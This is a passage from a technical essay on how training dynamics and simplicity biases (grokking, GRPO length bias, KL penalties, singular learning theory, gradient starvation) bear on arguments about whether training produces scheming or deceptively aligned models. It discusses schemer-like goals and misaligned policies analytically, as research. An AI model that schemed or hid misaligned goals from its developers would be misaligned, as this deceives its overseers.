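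The theory also predicts that memorising should be more efficient than learning the rule below some critical number of examples, because each new example adds something to memorise while the rule stays the same. Experiments with one-layer transformers confirmed that, for a given score, the norm needed for memorising grew with the number of examples, while the norm needed for the rule didn't.

To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on every sum until they had learned the rule, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero. As the theory predicted, the strength of the penalty made almost no difference to the subset size at which this happened. They also trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, close to the critical number, and at least six ended with clearly partial generalisation, including one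 that reached 83% accuracy on new sums.

The collapse, called *ungrokking*, is strong evidence against a general preference for rules that generalise, because training replaced a correct rule that the networks already had and that fitted the subset perfectly. It is compatible with a preference for simplicity, since a short list of answers may be simpler than a rule for modular addition.

But this preference comes from the weight penalty, which developers add on purpose, so it doesn't show what SGD would do alone. In the first example, plain gradient descent stays at $(3.4, 0.8)$ forever. With a weight penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$ and the same learning rate of 0.1, $w_1 + 2w_2$ still stays very close to 5, because moving away from 5 would raise the training loss. Moving along the line of solutions doesn't raise it, so the penalty pulls the weights towards $(1, 2)$, halving the distance about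 every 700 steps. After the first 700, the weights are near $(2.2, 1.4)$. Meanwhile, the training loss barely changes, but the output for the new input $(1, 0)$ falls from 3.4 towards 1.

*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) analyses this mechanism in linear models. Moving the weights within one subspace doesn't change the training predictions, so only the weight penalty acts there. Grokking takes time roughly proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$, which is 1,000 steps in the example, and momentum changes this time by a known factor.

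Grokking can also happen without a weight penalty, though it is slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their account. They speculate that gradient descent itself favours the same solutions as the penalty, but more weakly. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) finds that, in its model, late generalisation can persist without a penalty, although the penalty affects whether the network reaches a given level of test performance.

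A weight penalty may help for reasons other than favouring efficient circuits. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) agrees that a weight penalty is the most reliable way to produce grokking, but argues that it mainly stops the network from lowering its loss just by scaling up its weights. Scaling them up can cause rounding errors that halt learning.

A small Euclidean norm isn't essential either. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), networks trained with a penalty on the sum of the parameters' absolute values also grokked modular addition, even though the sum of squares rose. With two weights, for example, this penalty favours $(0, 2.5)$ over $(1, 2)$, although $(0, 2.5)$ has the larger sum of squares. The penalty also comes closer to favouring parameter simplicity than a penalty on the sum of squares does, because it tends to set weights to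 exactly zero.

Grokking with a weight penalty is also hard to assign to just one of the two readings. The penalty makes norm scarce, much as a small network makes parameters scarce. With the same norm, an efficient circuit can produce higher scores for the correct answers and so achieve a lower loss. Part of its advantage therefore comes from reward, but only because the penalty, which isn't part of the reward, made norm scarce.

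### Answer length in reinforcement learning

The update rule can also favour longer or shorter reasoning when the reward ignores length. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for training language models to reason. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average and divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. The result, called the advantage $A$, is positive for better-than-average answers and negative for worse ones. Leaving out a limit on the size of the changes, an answer $o$ with $|o|$ tokens contributes

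$$\frac{A}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t)$$

to the update, where $\pi_\theta(o_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$ after the question and the tokens before it. The sum is the direction that makes the whole answer more likely.

The division by $|o|$ introduces the bias. Suppose two wrong answers earn the same reward and each has an advantage of −1. An answer of 100 tokens gets a penalty of 0.01 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens gets only 0.001. Training therefore favours long answers among the wrong ones. Among correct answers, it favours short ones because they get a larger boost per token.

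*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias and proposed a corrected method, Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions by length and by the spread of rewards. Dividing by the spread gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, was trained on competition mathematics problems with each of the two methods, GRPO and Dr. GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept growing even when the reward was improving more slowly, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five sets of test problems, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and the model's reasoning performance did not suffer. Dr. GRPO also limited the growth in length in a comparison using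 a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

Developers had often taken longer answers as a sign that a model was learning to reason more carefully. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the growth to the bias, but they don't rule out more careful reasoning as another cause, since answers also grew under the corrected method. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides separate evidence that wrong answers contribute to the growth. It used a related training method with the same bias and found that models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote more than models trained only on correct ones.

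The effect on accuracy may be small. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected method to repeat its comparison of training on correct answers and training on incorrect ones, and the performance trends stayed the same. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers keep getting longer without becoming more accurate.

Developers can introduce such a preference unintentionally. Liu and colleagues also checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method, and found that all five divide by length even though PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried over a habit from training on text, where every sequence has the same length and the division changes only the overall scale.

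This is an unusually clear case of an extra criterion, because the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The division favours less computation when the model is right and more when it is wrong, so the criterion isn't simply a preference for speed.

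## How much reward will training give up for simplicity?

A preference for simplicity can be too weak to affect which model training produces. In the example of models A, B and C, training gives up 0.01 of reward for simplicity only if $\alpha$, the amount of reward that simplicity is worth, is larger than 0.01. Some theories predict a value for $\alpha$, and researchers have begun to look for the trade-off in real training runs.

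### Two views of one problem

Carlsmith reports Hubinger's claim that the two readings are two views of one question. More exactly, we can ask which model earns the most reward with the biases held fixed, or which model does best on the biases with the loss held fixed, and the answers should agree if we get the constants right.

To test this, let $R(m)$ be the reward of model $m$ and let $K(m)$ be its complexity, by whatever measure the biases respond to. The two questions become

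$$\max_m R(m) \ \text{ with } K(m) \le k, \qquad\qquad \min_m K(m) \ \text{ with } R(m) \ge r$$

If exactly one model solves the problem on the left, and $r$ is the reward it earns, then that model also solves the problem on the right. Otherwise, some simpler model would earn at least $r$. That model would also meet the limit $k$, so the first model would not be the only solution on the left. So Hubinger is right when the solution is unique and $k$ and $r$ match.

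The equivalence fails when models tie on reward. B and C both earn 0.91, so if the complexity limit allows both, either one solves the problem on the left, but only C solves the problem on the right. The two views can therefore give different answers when several kinds of model earn equal reward, which is the case that arguments about schemers start from.

SGD doesn't work with a fixed limit on complexity, though. It is more naturally described as favouring models with a high value of $R(m) - \alpha K(m)$, which isn't always equivalent to either problem. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) sets out the standard result that in convex problems (roughly, those with a single bowl-shaped valley) some weight $\alpha$ recovers the solution of the constrained problem. Without convexity, there may be no such weight. Suppose three models with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 earn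 rewards of 0.80, 0.84 and 0.90. With a complexity limit of 2, the middle model is the best choice. But on the weighted sum it beats the simplest model only if $\alpha$ is below 0.04 and the most complex one only if $\alpha$ is above 0.06, so no value of $\alpha$ selects it.

Even when the right penalty weight exists, it can be hard to find. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, it took seven training runs to find one that left about half of a network's parameters in use.

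Even a perfect duality wouldn't settle Carlsmith's question about the house buyer, which is what quantity to use for predictions. If simplicity is worth 0.01 of reward and the candidates' rewards differ by 0.1, we can predict which one training will select by comparing rewards alone, but if their rewards differ by 0.001, we also need to know which is simpler. We need an estimate of $\alpha$ to tell which case applies.

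### An exact exchange rate

Reinforcement learning on language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For this case, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give an exact exchange rate. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the starting model produces output $x$, and $\pi(x)$ the probability after training. The objective is

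$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as the new model favours outputs that the old one rarely produced. The distribution that maximises the objective is

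$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) rewrites the objective in terms of $\pi^*$:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so no other distribution does as well.

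This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. For any two outputs $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\, e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model is 1,000 times as likely to give a simple answer as a complex one. Training makes the two equally likely if the complex answer earns $\beta \ln 1000$ more reward, which is about 0.69 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

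| $\beta$ | Reward advantage needed for even odds | Final odds if the complex answer earns 0.01 more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 990 to 1 for the simple answer |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 905 to 1 for the simple answer |
| 0.01 | 0.069 | 368 to 1 for the simple answer |
| 0.001 | 0.0069 | 22 to 1 for the complex answer |

If both answers earn the same reward, the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 whatever the value of $\beta$, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. A weaker penalty therefore makes the prior close to a pure tiebreaker, which a small difference in reward can override but which still sets the odds between equally rewarded answers. If developers remove the penalty altogether, any way of dividing all the probability among the highest-scoring outputs maximises the objective. Any tiebreaking then has to come from the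 starting point or the update rule.

Carlsmith imagines, with a made-up figure, that there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal. By the formula above, overcoming prior odds of that size would take a reward advantage of 6.9 with $\beta$ at 0.1, or 0.069 with $\beta$ at 0.001. He also gives a more optimistic estimate. If each training step can at least halve the range of possible goals, 100 extra steps would be enough, which isn't many in a very large training run.

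But the formula is about outputs, and two models with different goals can produce the same outputs with the same probabilities. They then earn the same reward and incur the same penalty, so the objective can't favour either. The formula also has no term for simplicity. It trades reward against probability under the starting model, so simple outputs benefit only if that model already gives them higher probability.

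In practice, training may not follow the stated exchange rate. Developers have to estimate the divergence from samples of the model's outputs. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) analysed four common ways to estimate it and found that only one gives the correct gradient on average. Another has an average gradient of zero, so on average it doesn't move the model towards the starting model, however large $\beta$ is. The version popularised by GRPO also gives a biased gradient and doesn't optimise the intended objective. A developer who sets $\beta$ to 0.1 therefore can't assume that a reward advantage of 0.69 will offset prior odds of 1,000 to 1.

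Stopping training early can have a similar effect to a penalty. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a chosen threshold. Hubinger's duality is strongest here because expected reward is linear in the output probabilities and the divergence is convex, so the best distribution within a given threshold is also the best one for some value of $\beta$.

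But the matching value of $\beta$ depends on the rewards. Suppose the simple and complex answers are the only possible outputs. If the complex answer's reward advantage is 0.69, it can reach even odds under either a divergence limit of 2.76 nats or a penalty with $\beta = 0.1$. If the advantage shrinks to 0.01, the highest-reward distribution within the limit is still an even split, but the same penalty would give odds of 905 to 1 for the simple answer. So under a limit, even a tiny reward advantage can overcome the prior if training continues long enough to reach that limit.

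### The cost of complexity

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, provides an exchange rate for regions of parameter space. It describes Bayesian learning, which starts with a prior density $\varphi(w)$ over parameter settings $w$ and gives more weight to those that fit the data. After $n$ examples, the weight of a region $U$ is

$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-n L_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

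where $L_n(w)$ is the average loss on those examples. The *free energy* of the region is $-\ln Z_n(U)$, so a lower free energy means a higher probability. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, use Watanabe's approximation, which without its smaller terms is

$$F_n(U) \approx n L_n(u) + \lambda(u) \ln n$$

Here $u$ is the best parameter setting in the region, and $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient*, a measure of complexity.

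The coefficient $\lambda$ describes how quickly the set of nearly optimal settings shrinks as we require a loss closer to the lowest. If the loss rises with the square of the distance from $u$ along one parameter, settings within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss lie within about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of $u$ along that parameter. Their volume is then proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so the parameter adds 1/2 to $\lambda$. If the loss rises with the fourth power, the parameter adds only 1/4, and if the parameter doesn't affect the loss, it adds nothing. So $\lambda$ is roughly half the number of parameters that a solution has to set precisely, with those that need less precision counting for less. This makes it closer to parameter simplicity than to re-writing simplicity.

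The logarithm appears because settings whose losses differ by much less than $1/n$ are hard to tell apart with $n$ examples. The volume of settings that fit about as well as the best one is therefore proportional to $(1/n)^\lambda$, and its negative logarithm is $\lambda \ln n$.

Take a simple region with a loss of 0.50 and $\lambda = 10$, and a complex one with a loss of 0.49 and $\lambda = 50$:

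| Examples | Free energy, simple region | Free energy, complex region |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 835 |
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,361 |
| 100,000 | 50,115 | 49,576 |

The two regions have equal free energy when $n/\ln n = 40/0.01 = 4{,}000$, at about 43,000 examples. Up to that point, Bayesian learning favours the simpler model despite its worse loss. The change is abrupt because probabilities depend exponentially on free energy. With another 1,000 examples, the odds in favour of the complex region rise from even to more than 8,000 to 1.

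On this account, one unit of $\lambda$ is worth $(\ln n)/n$ of loss, which is 0.0009 with 10,000 examples and 0.000014 with a million. Learning therefore gives up less accuracy for simplicity as data grows. But when two regions have equal loss, more data strengthens the preference for the simpler one. Its advantage is $40 \ln n$, which doubles from 276 to 553 as the number of examples rises from a thousand to a million. So even unlimited data wouldn't remove a Bayesian learner's preference for the simpler of two rules that fit equally well.

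### Evidence of the trade-off

Carroll and colleagues looked for this trade-off in small transformers with 2.65 million parameters. Each training sequence contained 16 pairs, each with an input and a noisy answer, generated from a hidden list of eight numbers called a task. The network had to work out the task from the earlier pairs and predict the next answer. The tasks came from a fixed set of $M$, so there were two good strategies. One is ridge regression, which works for any task. The other is to learn the $M$ tasks themselves and judge which one the current sequence comes from. This specialised strategy always has a lower loss on the training tasks, but it does worse on new ones and needs more stored information as $M$ grows.

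With few tasks, the networks went straight to the specialised strategy. With 16 to 128 tasks, they first moved towards ridge regression and later moved away from it, so their loss on new tasks fell and then rose again. With 362 or more, they moved to ridge regression and stayed there.

To see whether complexity could explain this pattern, Carroll and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for the trained networks by sampling nearby parameter settings and measuring how much the loss rose. As the formula predicts, $\lambda$ for the specialised strategy increased with the number of tasks and overtook the value for ridge regression at around the point where networks began to use ridge regression temporarily. Above 32 tasks, however, the estimate unexpectedly stopped rising, possibly because the networks hadn't fully learned the specialised strategy.

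The networks with 362 or more tasks provide the most direct evidence that training can give up some reward for simplicity, because they never adopted the slightly better strategy. But the formula predicts that they eventually would. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity and too little training among the possible reasons they didn't, and reach no firm conclusion.

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a similar formula predicts how transformers divide their behaviour between a specialised and a general strategy. After $N$ training steps, the log-odds in favour of the specialised one are

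$$\gamma N^{1-a}\,\Delta L - \ln 2\,\left(K_{\text{spec}}^{\,b} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\,b}\right)$$

where $\Delta L$ is its advantage in loss and each $K$ is the size of a strategy's code and data after compression. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three numbers, $\gamma$, $a$ and $b$, to the networks' predictions in each type of task. For regression tasks, the formula explained 97% of the variation in those predictions on average. It also correctly predicted that the time before a network switches to the specialised strategy grows faster than in proportion to the number of tasks, although the last two switches came later than expected.

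The fitted penalty on complexity was weaker in wider networks, which memorised more. If that holds for much larger models, training will give up less accuracy for simplicity in them than it did in these small networks.

Wurgaft and colleagues built a preference for simple strategies into the formula, so a good fit doesn't show why simplicity matters. Removing that preference made the predictions worse, so something favours the general strategy at first. Networks may just learn the general strategy sooner.

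### A mouse looking for cheese

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning. They replaced the loss with *regret*, the gap between the best possible average reward and the reward a model earns:

$$F_n(U) \approx n G_n(u) + \lambda(u) \ln n$$

where $G_n$ is the estimated regret and $n$ now counts episodes. The derivation assumes that no episode can earn more than the optimal reward from its starting position, which rules out many environments that involve luck.

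They tested the idea on a network that moves a mouse around an 11-by-11 grid to find cheese. In the setting they studied most closely, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random square in the rest. The network typically went through three stages. First it moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Then it headed for the top-left corner, picking up the cheese if it was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the average estimate of $\lambda$ rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third, while regret fell.

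The results fit the theory's prediction that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. But a network that learns easy behaviours first would go through similar stages, so the results don't show that SGD was trading off simplicity against regret. The rewards did affect the timing. When Elliott and colleagues discounted delayed rewards less, which reduced the benefit of a direct route, the network took longer to reach the second stage, and in some settings it skipped that stage.

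During the final stage, the estimate of $\lambda$ gradually fell in every run, although the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as SGD moving to simpler representations of the same policy. This looks like a preference for simplicity that doesn't depend on reward, but it didn't affect what the mouse did.

Early stopping, by contrast, could have affected it a great deal. If Elliott and colleagues had stopped one of the runs at its 2,000th checkpoint, they would have had a network that headed for the corner rather than the cheese. They argue that a simpler but misaligned policy can be preferable in the same way whenever

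$$\Delta\lambda > \frac{n}{\ln n}\,\Delta G$$

where $\Delta\lambda$ is how much simpler it is and $\Delta G$ is how much more regret it has. More training makes this condition harder to satisfy, unless the two policies have equal regret in training, as they would if the cheese were always in the top-left corner.

### Does SGD pay the same price?

All these free-energy formulas describe Bayesian learning, not SGD. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) treats the two as separate learning methods and describes the Bayesian one as the best understood for models of this kind. Elliott and colleagues call the exact relationship between the two an open problem.

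*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out assumptions under which SGD behaves like a sampler. They are that the steps are small, each batch is a small part of the data, and the gradient noise changes slowly across parameter settings. SGD then visits parameter settings with a probability proportional to $e^{-L(w)/T}$. The temperature $T$ is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to both the batch size and the number of examples.

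In this approximation, $T$ takes the place of $1/n$ in the free energy, so training will accept about $T \ln(1/T)$ more loss to lower $\lambda$ by one. At a temperature of 0.0001, that is 0.0009. Doubling the batch size halves the temperature and reduces the acceptable increase in loss to 0.0005. With no noise, training accepts no extra loss, and simplicity can only decide between models with equal loss.

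However, a training run may be far too short for a sampler to move between regions. If a barrier in the loss separates two regions, the typical time noise takes to carry the network across it grows roughly as $e^{h/T}$, where $h$ is the height of the barrier and $T$ is the temperature. With $h = 0.01$ and $T = 0.0001$, this factor is $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, so the network would in effect stay wherever it first settled, even if the other region had a much lower free energy. Large networks may have routes around such barriers, but we can't tell that from the free energy.

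SGD's noise also stops when the model fits the data exactly. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies gradient descent with random noise added at every step, even after an exact fit. It finds a pull towards the parts of the zero-loss set where more directions leave the loss unchanged, and the pull grows very strong close to them. This resembles a preference for low $\lambda$, but under SGD the pull would stop when the noise does. The network with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ that started at $(3, 0)$ stays at $(3.4, 0.8)$ once it gets there, while a Bayesian learner would spread its probability along the whole line of solutions.

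The formulas also leave it unclear what counts as more data. In the Bayesian formula, going through the same 10,000 examples again adds nothing, so the simple region in the earlier example would stay ahead forever. But SGD changes the network on every pass and might move to the complex region. Elliott and colleagues count every episode used in training, which makes sense when each one is new but is harder to justify when training reuses a fixed set of examples.

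Grokking is also hard to explain with the two main terms of the free energy. If the memorised answers and the simpler rule have the same loss, these terms favour the rule at every $n$, so they can't account for the delay before the network switches to it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the smaller terms, which they otherwise ignore, could describe such a switch.

SGD closely matched random sampling in Mingard and colleagues' main experiment, which suggests that the Bayesian picture is sometimes a good approximation, though the match was much poorer when some labels were wrong. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which some places are easier to reach than others. They find that, with reasonable settings, SGD settles locally into a version of the Bayesian distribution adjusted for which regions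 SGD can reach.

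## Does being learned sooner decide which solution wins?

If SGD can only settle in regions it reaches, a solution it reaches early has an advantage over one that takes longer. Neither reading quite fits this advantage. It comes from reward, since each step goes in the direction that improves the score fastest from the network's current position. But the fastest improvement now may lead to a solution that ends up scoring no better than another, or even worse, so knowing the final reward of every possible solution wouldn't be enough to tell which one SGD would find. The extra-criteria reading treats speed of learning as a property that SGD selects for in finished models, but SGD never compares a quickly learned model with a slowly learned one.

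### Why strong patterns come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the order of learning for a linear network with two layers of weights. They split the relationship between inputs and correct outputs into separate patterns, each linking a combination of input features to a combination of outputs. A pattern's strength $s$ measures how strongly the two combinations go together in the data. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights keep the patterns from interfering, two numbers describe the network's progress on each pattern: $a$, the weight into the hidden layer, and $b$, the weight out of it. The network has learned the pattern when $ab = s$.

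Gradient descent on the error $\frac{1}{2}(s - ab)^2$ gives

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b(s - ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a(s - ab)$$

where $\tau$ is 1 divided by the learning rate. Each weight grows at a speed proportional to the other, so small weights grow slowly at first. If the two start equal, their product $u = ab$ follows

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s - u)$$

and the time it takes to grow from $u_0$ to $u$ is

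$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{u(s - u_0)}{u_0(s - u)}$$

Apart from the logarithm, this time is inversely proportional to $s$. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a starting product of one millionth, the network has half learned a pattern of strength 4 after about 1,900 steps and a pattern of strength 1 after about 6,900. The ratio of these times is 3.6, and it approaches 4 as the starting weights get smaller. When the stronger pattern is half learned, the weaker one has reached less than 0.005% of its final size.

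The network first learns the pattern that earns more reward. While both products are small and equal, the strong pattern reduces the loss 16 times as fast as the weak one, because the rate is proportional to $us^2$. With enough hidden units and time, the network learns both patterns, so the order doesn't affect where training ends. A developer would get a simpler network only by stopping early, at, say, 4,000 steps, when the network had learned the strong pattern and almost nothing of the weak one.

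Saxe and colleagues got similar learning curves from a nonlinear network on the same task, though they expect the match to depend on the problem. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes the same behaviour in a simplified attention model, which learns features one at a time, starting with the most prominent. The model's loss stays level for long periods and drops abruptly when it learns a new feature.

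The loss alone doesn't determine the order, because a different optimiser can change it. Muon, a recent optimiser for weight matrices, makes updates about equally large in every direction. In the example, $a$ and $b$ would then grow at the same constant speed for both patterns. Their product would grow with the square of time and reach 1 in half the time it needs to reach 4, so the network would finish learning the weak pattern first. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) concludes that an idealised version of Muon learns all the patterns at the same time and so loses this type of simplicity bias. According to *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026), the noise from small batches restores the original order.

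### How one cue can starve another

In that network, learning one pattern leaves the error on the others untouched. When two cues predict the same label, they share a single error. Take the coloured shapes again, with colour coded as $\pm 2$ and form as $\pm 1$, but let the classifier multiply two weights for each cue. Call the products $u_c$ for colour and $u_s$ for form. The error on every training picture is $e = 1 - 2u_c - u_s$, and if each pair of weights starts equal,

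$$\tau\frac{du_c}{dt} = 4u_c e, \qquad \tau\frac{du_s}{dt} = 2u_s e$$

$u_c$ always grows twice as fast as $u_s$ in proportion to its size. If both start at 0.001, training ends with colour supplying 98% of the output and form 2%. With only one weight per cue, the split was 80 to 20. The classifier could have reached zero loss using form alone, but colour brings the error down first, and both products stop changing once $e$ is zero.

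The usual loss for classifiers never reaches zero, but it has a similar effect. If $m$ is the network's score in favour of the right answer, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$ and the push to raise the score is $1/(1 + e^m)$. This push is 0.5 when $m$ is zero and 0.0067 when $m$ is 5. A network that already gets a score of 5 from colour therefore has about 75 times less push to learn form than a network with a score of zero.

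*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for this, in a case where frequent features slowed the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a switch to Adam all failed to bring back the curved boundary, but a penalty on large outputs restored it. The penalty limits how confident the network can become from the horizontal coordinate alone, so some error remains to drive learning of the vertical one.

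Pezeshki and colleagues also proved, for a simplified network with two overlapping features, that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. They explain starvation by the order of learning, but the theorem doesn't depend on order. It describes the lowest point of a loss with a weight penalty, and their simplified network has only one such point, which training would reach from any start. The stronger feature wins there because it produces the same score with smaller weights. So a network may ignore a slowly learned feature because of the order of learning or because the objective itself favours the other feature.

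### Ignoring 249 good features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets to measure how completely a simple feature can stop a network from using complex ones. In one, each example is a list of 50 numbers. The first is the simple feature, positive for one class and negative for the other. Each of the other 49 also determines the class perfectly, but the two classes alternate across five bands of its values, so a rule based on it needs a boundary with at least four straight pieces.

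Shah and colleagues trained several kinds of network, then shuffled the values of some features between examples to break their link with the label. Shuffling all 49 complex features did not affect how well the networks told the classes apart, while shuffling the one simple feature reduced them to chance. The result was the same with 249 complex features. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was missing from the data.

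A second dataset joined each picture of a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, and each 1 to a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks all relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle. This is weaker evidence for a preference at equal reward, because the digits were also the better cue. A network trained to tell the cars from the trucks reached only 95.4% accuracy.

In the most striking experiment, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while the complex ones always did. The networks still relied on the simple feature, and so misclassified about 5% of new examples. But they got between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples right, more than the 95% possible with the simple feature alone. They had presumably memorised most of the exceptions, which would have left little error to drive further learning. If every batch had contained new examples,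 memorising wouldn't have helped, and the 5% of mistakes would have kept pushing the networks towards the complex features. The experiment therefore doesn't show that this loss of accuracy would last indefinitely under SGD.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with digits and vehicles on a small network, which again relied on the digits. Training with Muon made no difference, so whatever effect Muon has on the order of learning in linear networks, it wasn't enough to change the solution here. Yunis then restarted training many times, each time blocking the directions in the weights that had mattered most in earlier rounds. The network eventually came to rely heavily on the vehicles, with training error still near zero. Ordinary training had therefore missed an available solution that used the vehicles, though that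 solution had higher error on held-out pictures. The method also failed on larger image networks.

### A fast cue need not be a simple one

The complex features in these experiments are also slower to learn, so the results don't separate simplicity from speed of learning. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) come closer to separating them in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. In most of their experiments, they raised a feature's availability just by multiplying its values by a constant. This hardly changes the length of a program that uses the feature, but a small change in the weights then has a larger effect on the output.

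When two features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. In one setting, they favoured a feature that was right 85% of the time over one that was right 90% of the time when the first was 64 times as large. Linear models showed little of this bias. Networks with a single hidden layer of nonlinear units showed it, and deeper networks showed more. In another test, pictures contained a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. When the circle was larger, an 18-layer image network leaned towards its colour even when the square's colour was more reliable, although a circle's colour is no simpler to read than a square's.

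*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, reviews evidence that networks learn simple statistics first, such as averages before correlations. It warns that the real bias may be towards frequent patterns, which in nature may happen to be easy to describe simply. Availability and predictivity are also hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a misleading label had higher measured availability when it was more strongly correlated with the true one.

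*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers another account, in which the order of learning plays no part. It treats learning as a search for the shortest total description of a rule and the labels it fails to predict. As with free energy, a simple but less accurate rule wins when there are few examples and loses to a complex but accurate one when there are many. On a partly artificial benchmark, the features that networks used changed with the amount of data as this theory predicts. To decide between the two accounts, an experimenter could change which cue the network learns first without changing the data. If compression is the whole explanation, this shouldn't affect which cue the network ends up using.

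### Does the path matter in the end?

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes two ways that training might work. With *high path dependence*, separate training runs can produce very different models, depending on what each run learns along the way. Predicting the result then depends on how many steps it takes to reach each kind of model and how much each step improves performance. With *low path dependence*, similar training processes all reach essentially the same simple solution.

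He offers evidence for both high and low path dependence. For high path dependence, he cites a study in which researchers trained copies of the language model BERT further on identical data and found that some generalised completely differently from others. He also points out that some reinforcement learning runs can learn the task while identical runs learn almost nothing. For low path dependence, he cites grokking, in which a general rule replaces memorised answers late in training, and the match that Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and random sampling. He presented the two as ends of a continuum and leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

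More recent work suggests the answer depends on the training settings. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image network from starting weights of different sizes, the largest 25 times the smallest. With plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128, every version got at least 99.5% of the training images right. Accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left this gap almost unchanged.

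| Training method (batches of 128) | Gap in test accuracy between starting sizes |
|---|---|
| SGD, low learning rate | 26.5 points |
| AdamW | 4.7 points |
| Adam | 4.3 points |
| Muon | 4.0 points |
| SGD with a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images | 0.0 points |

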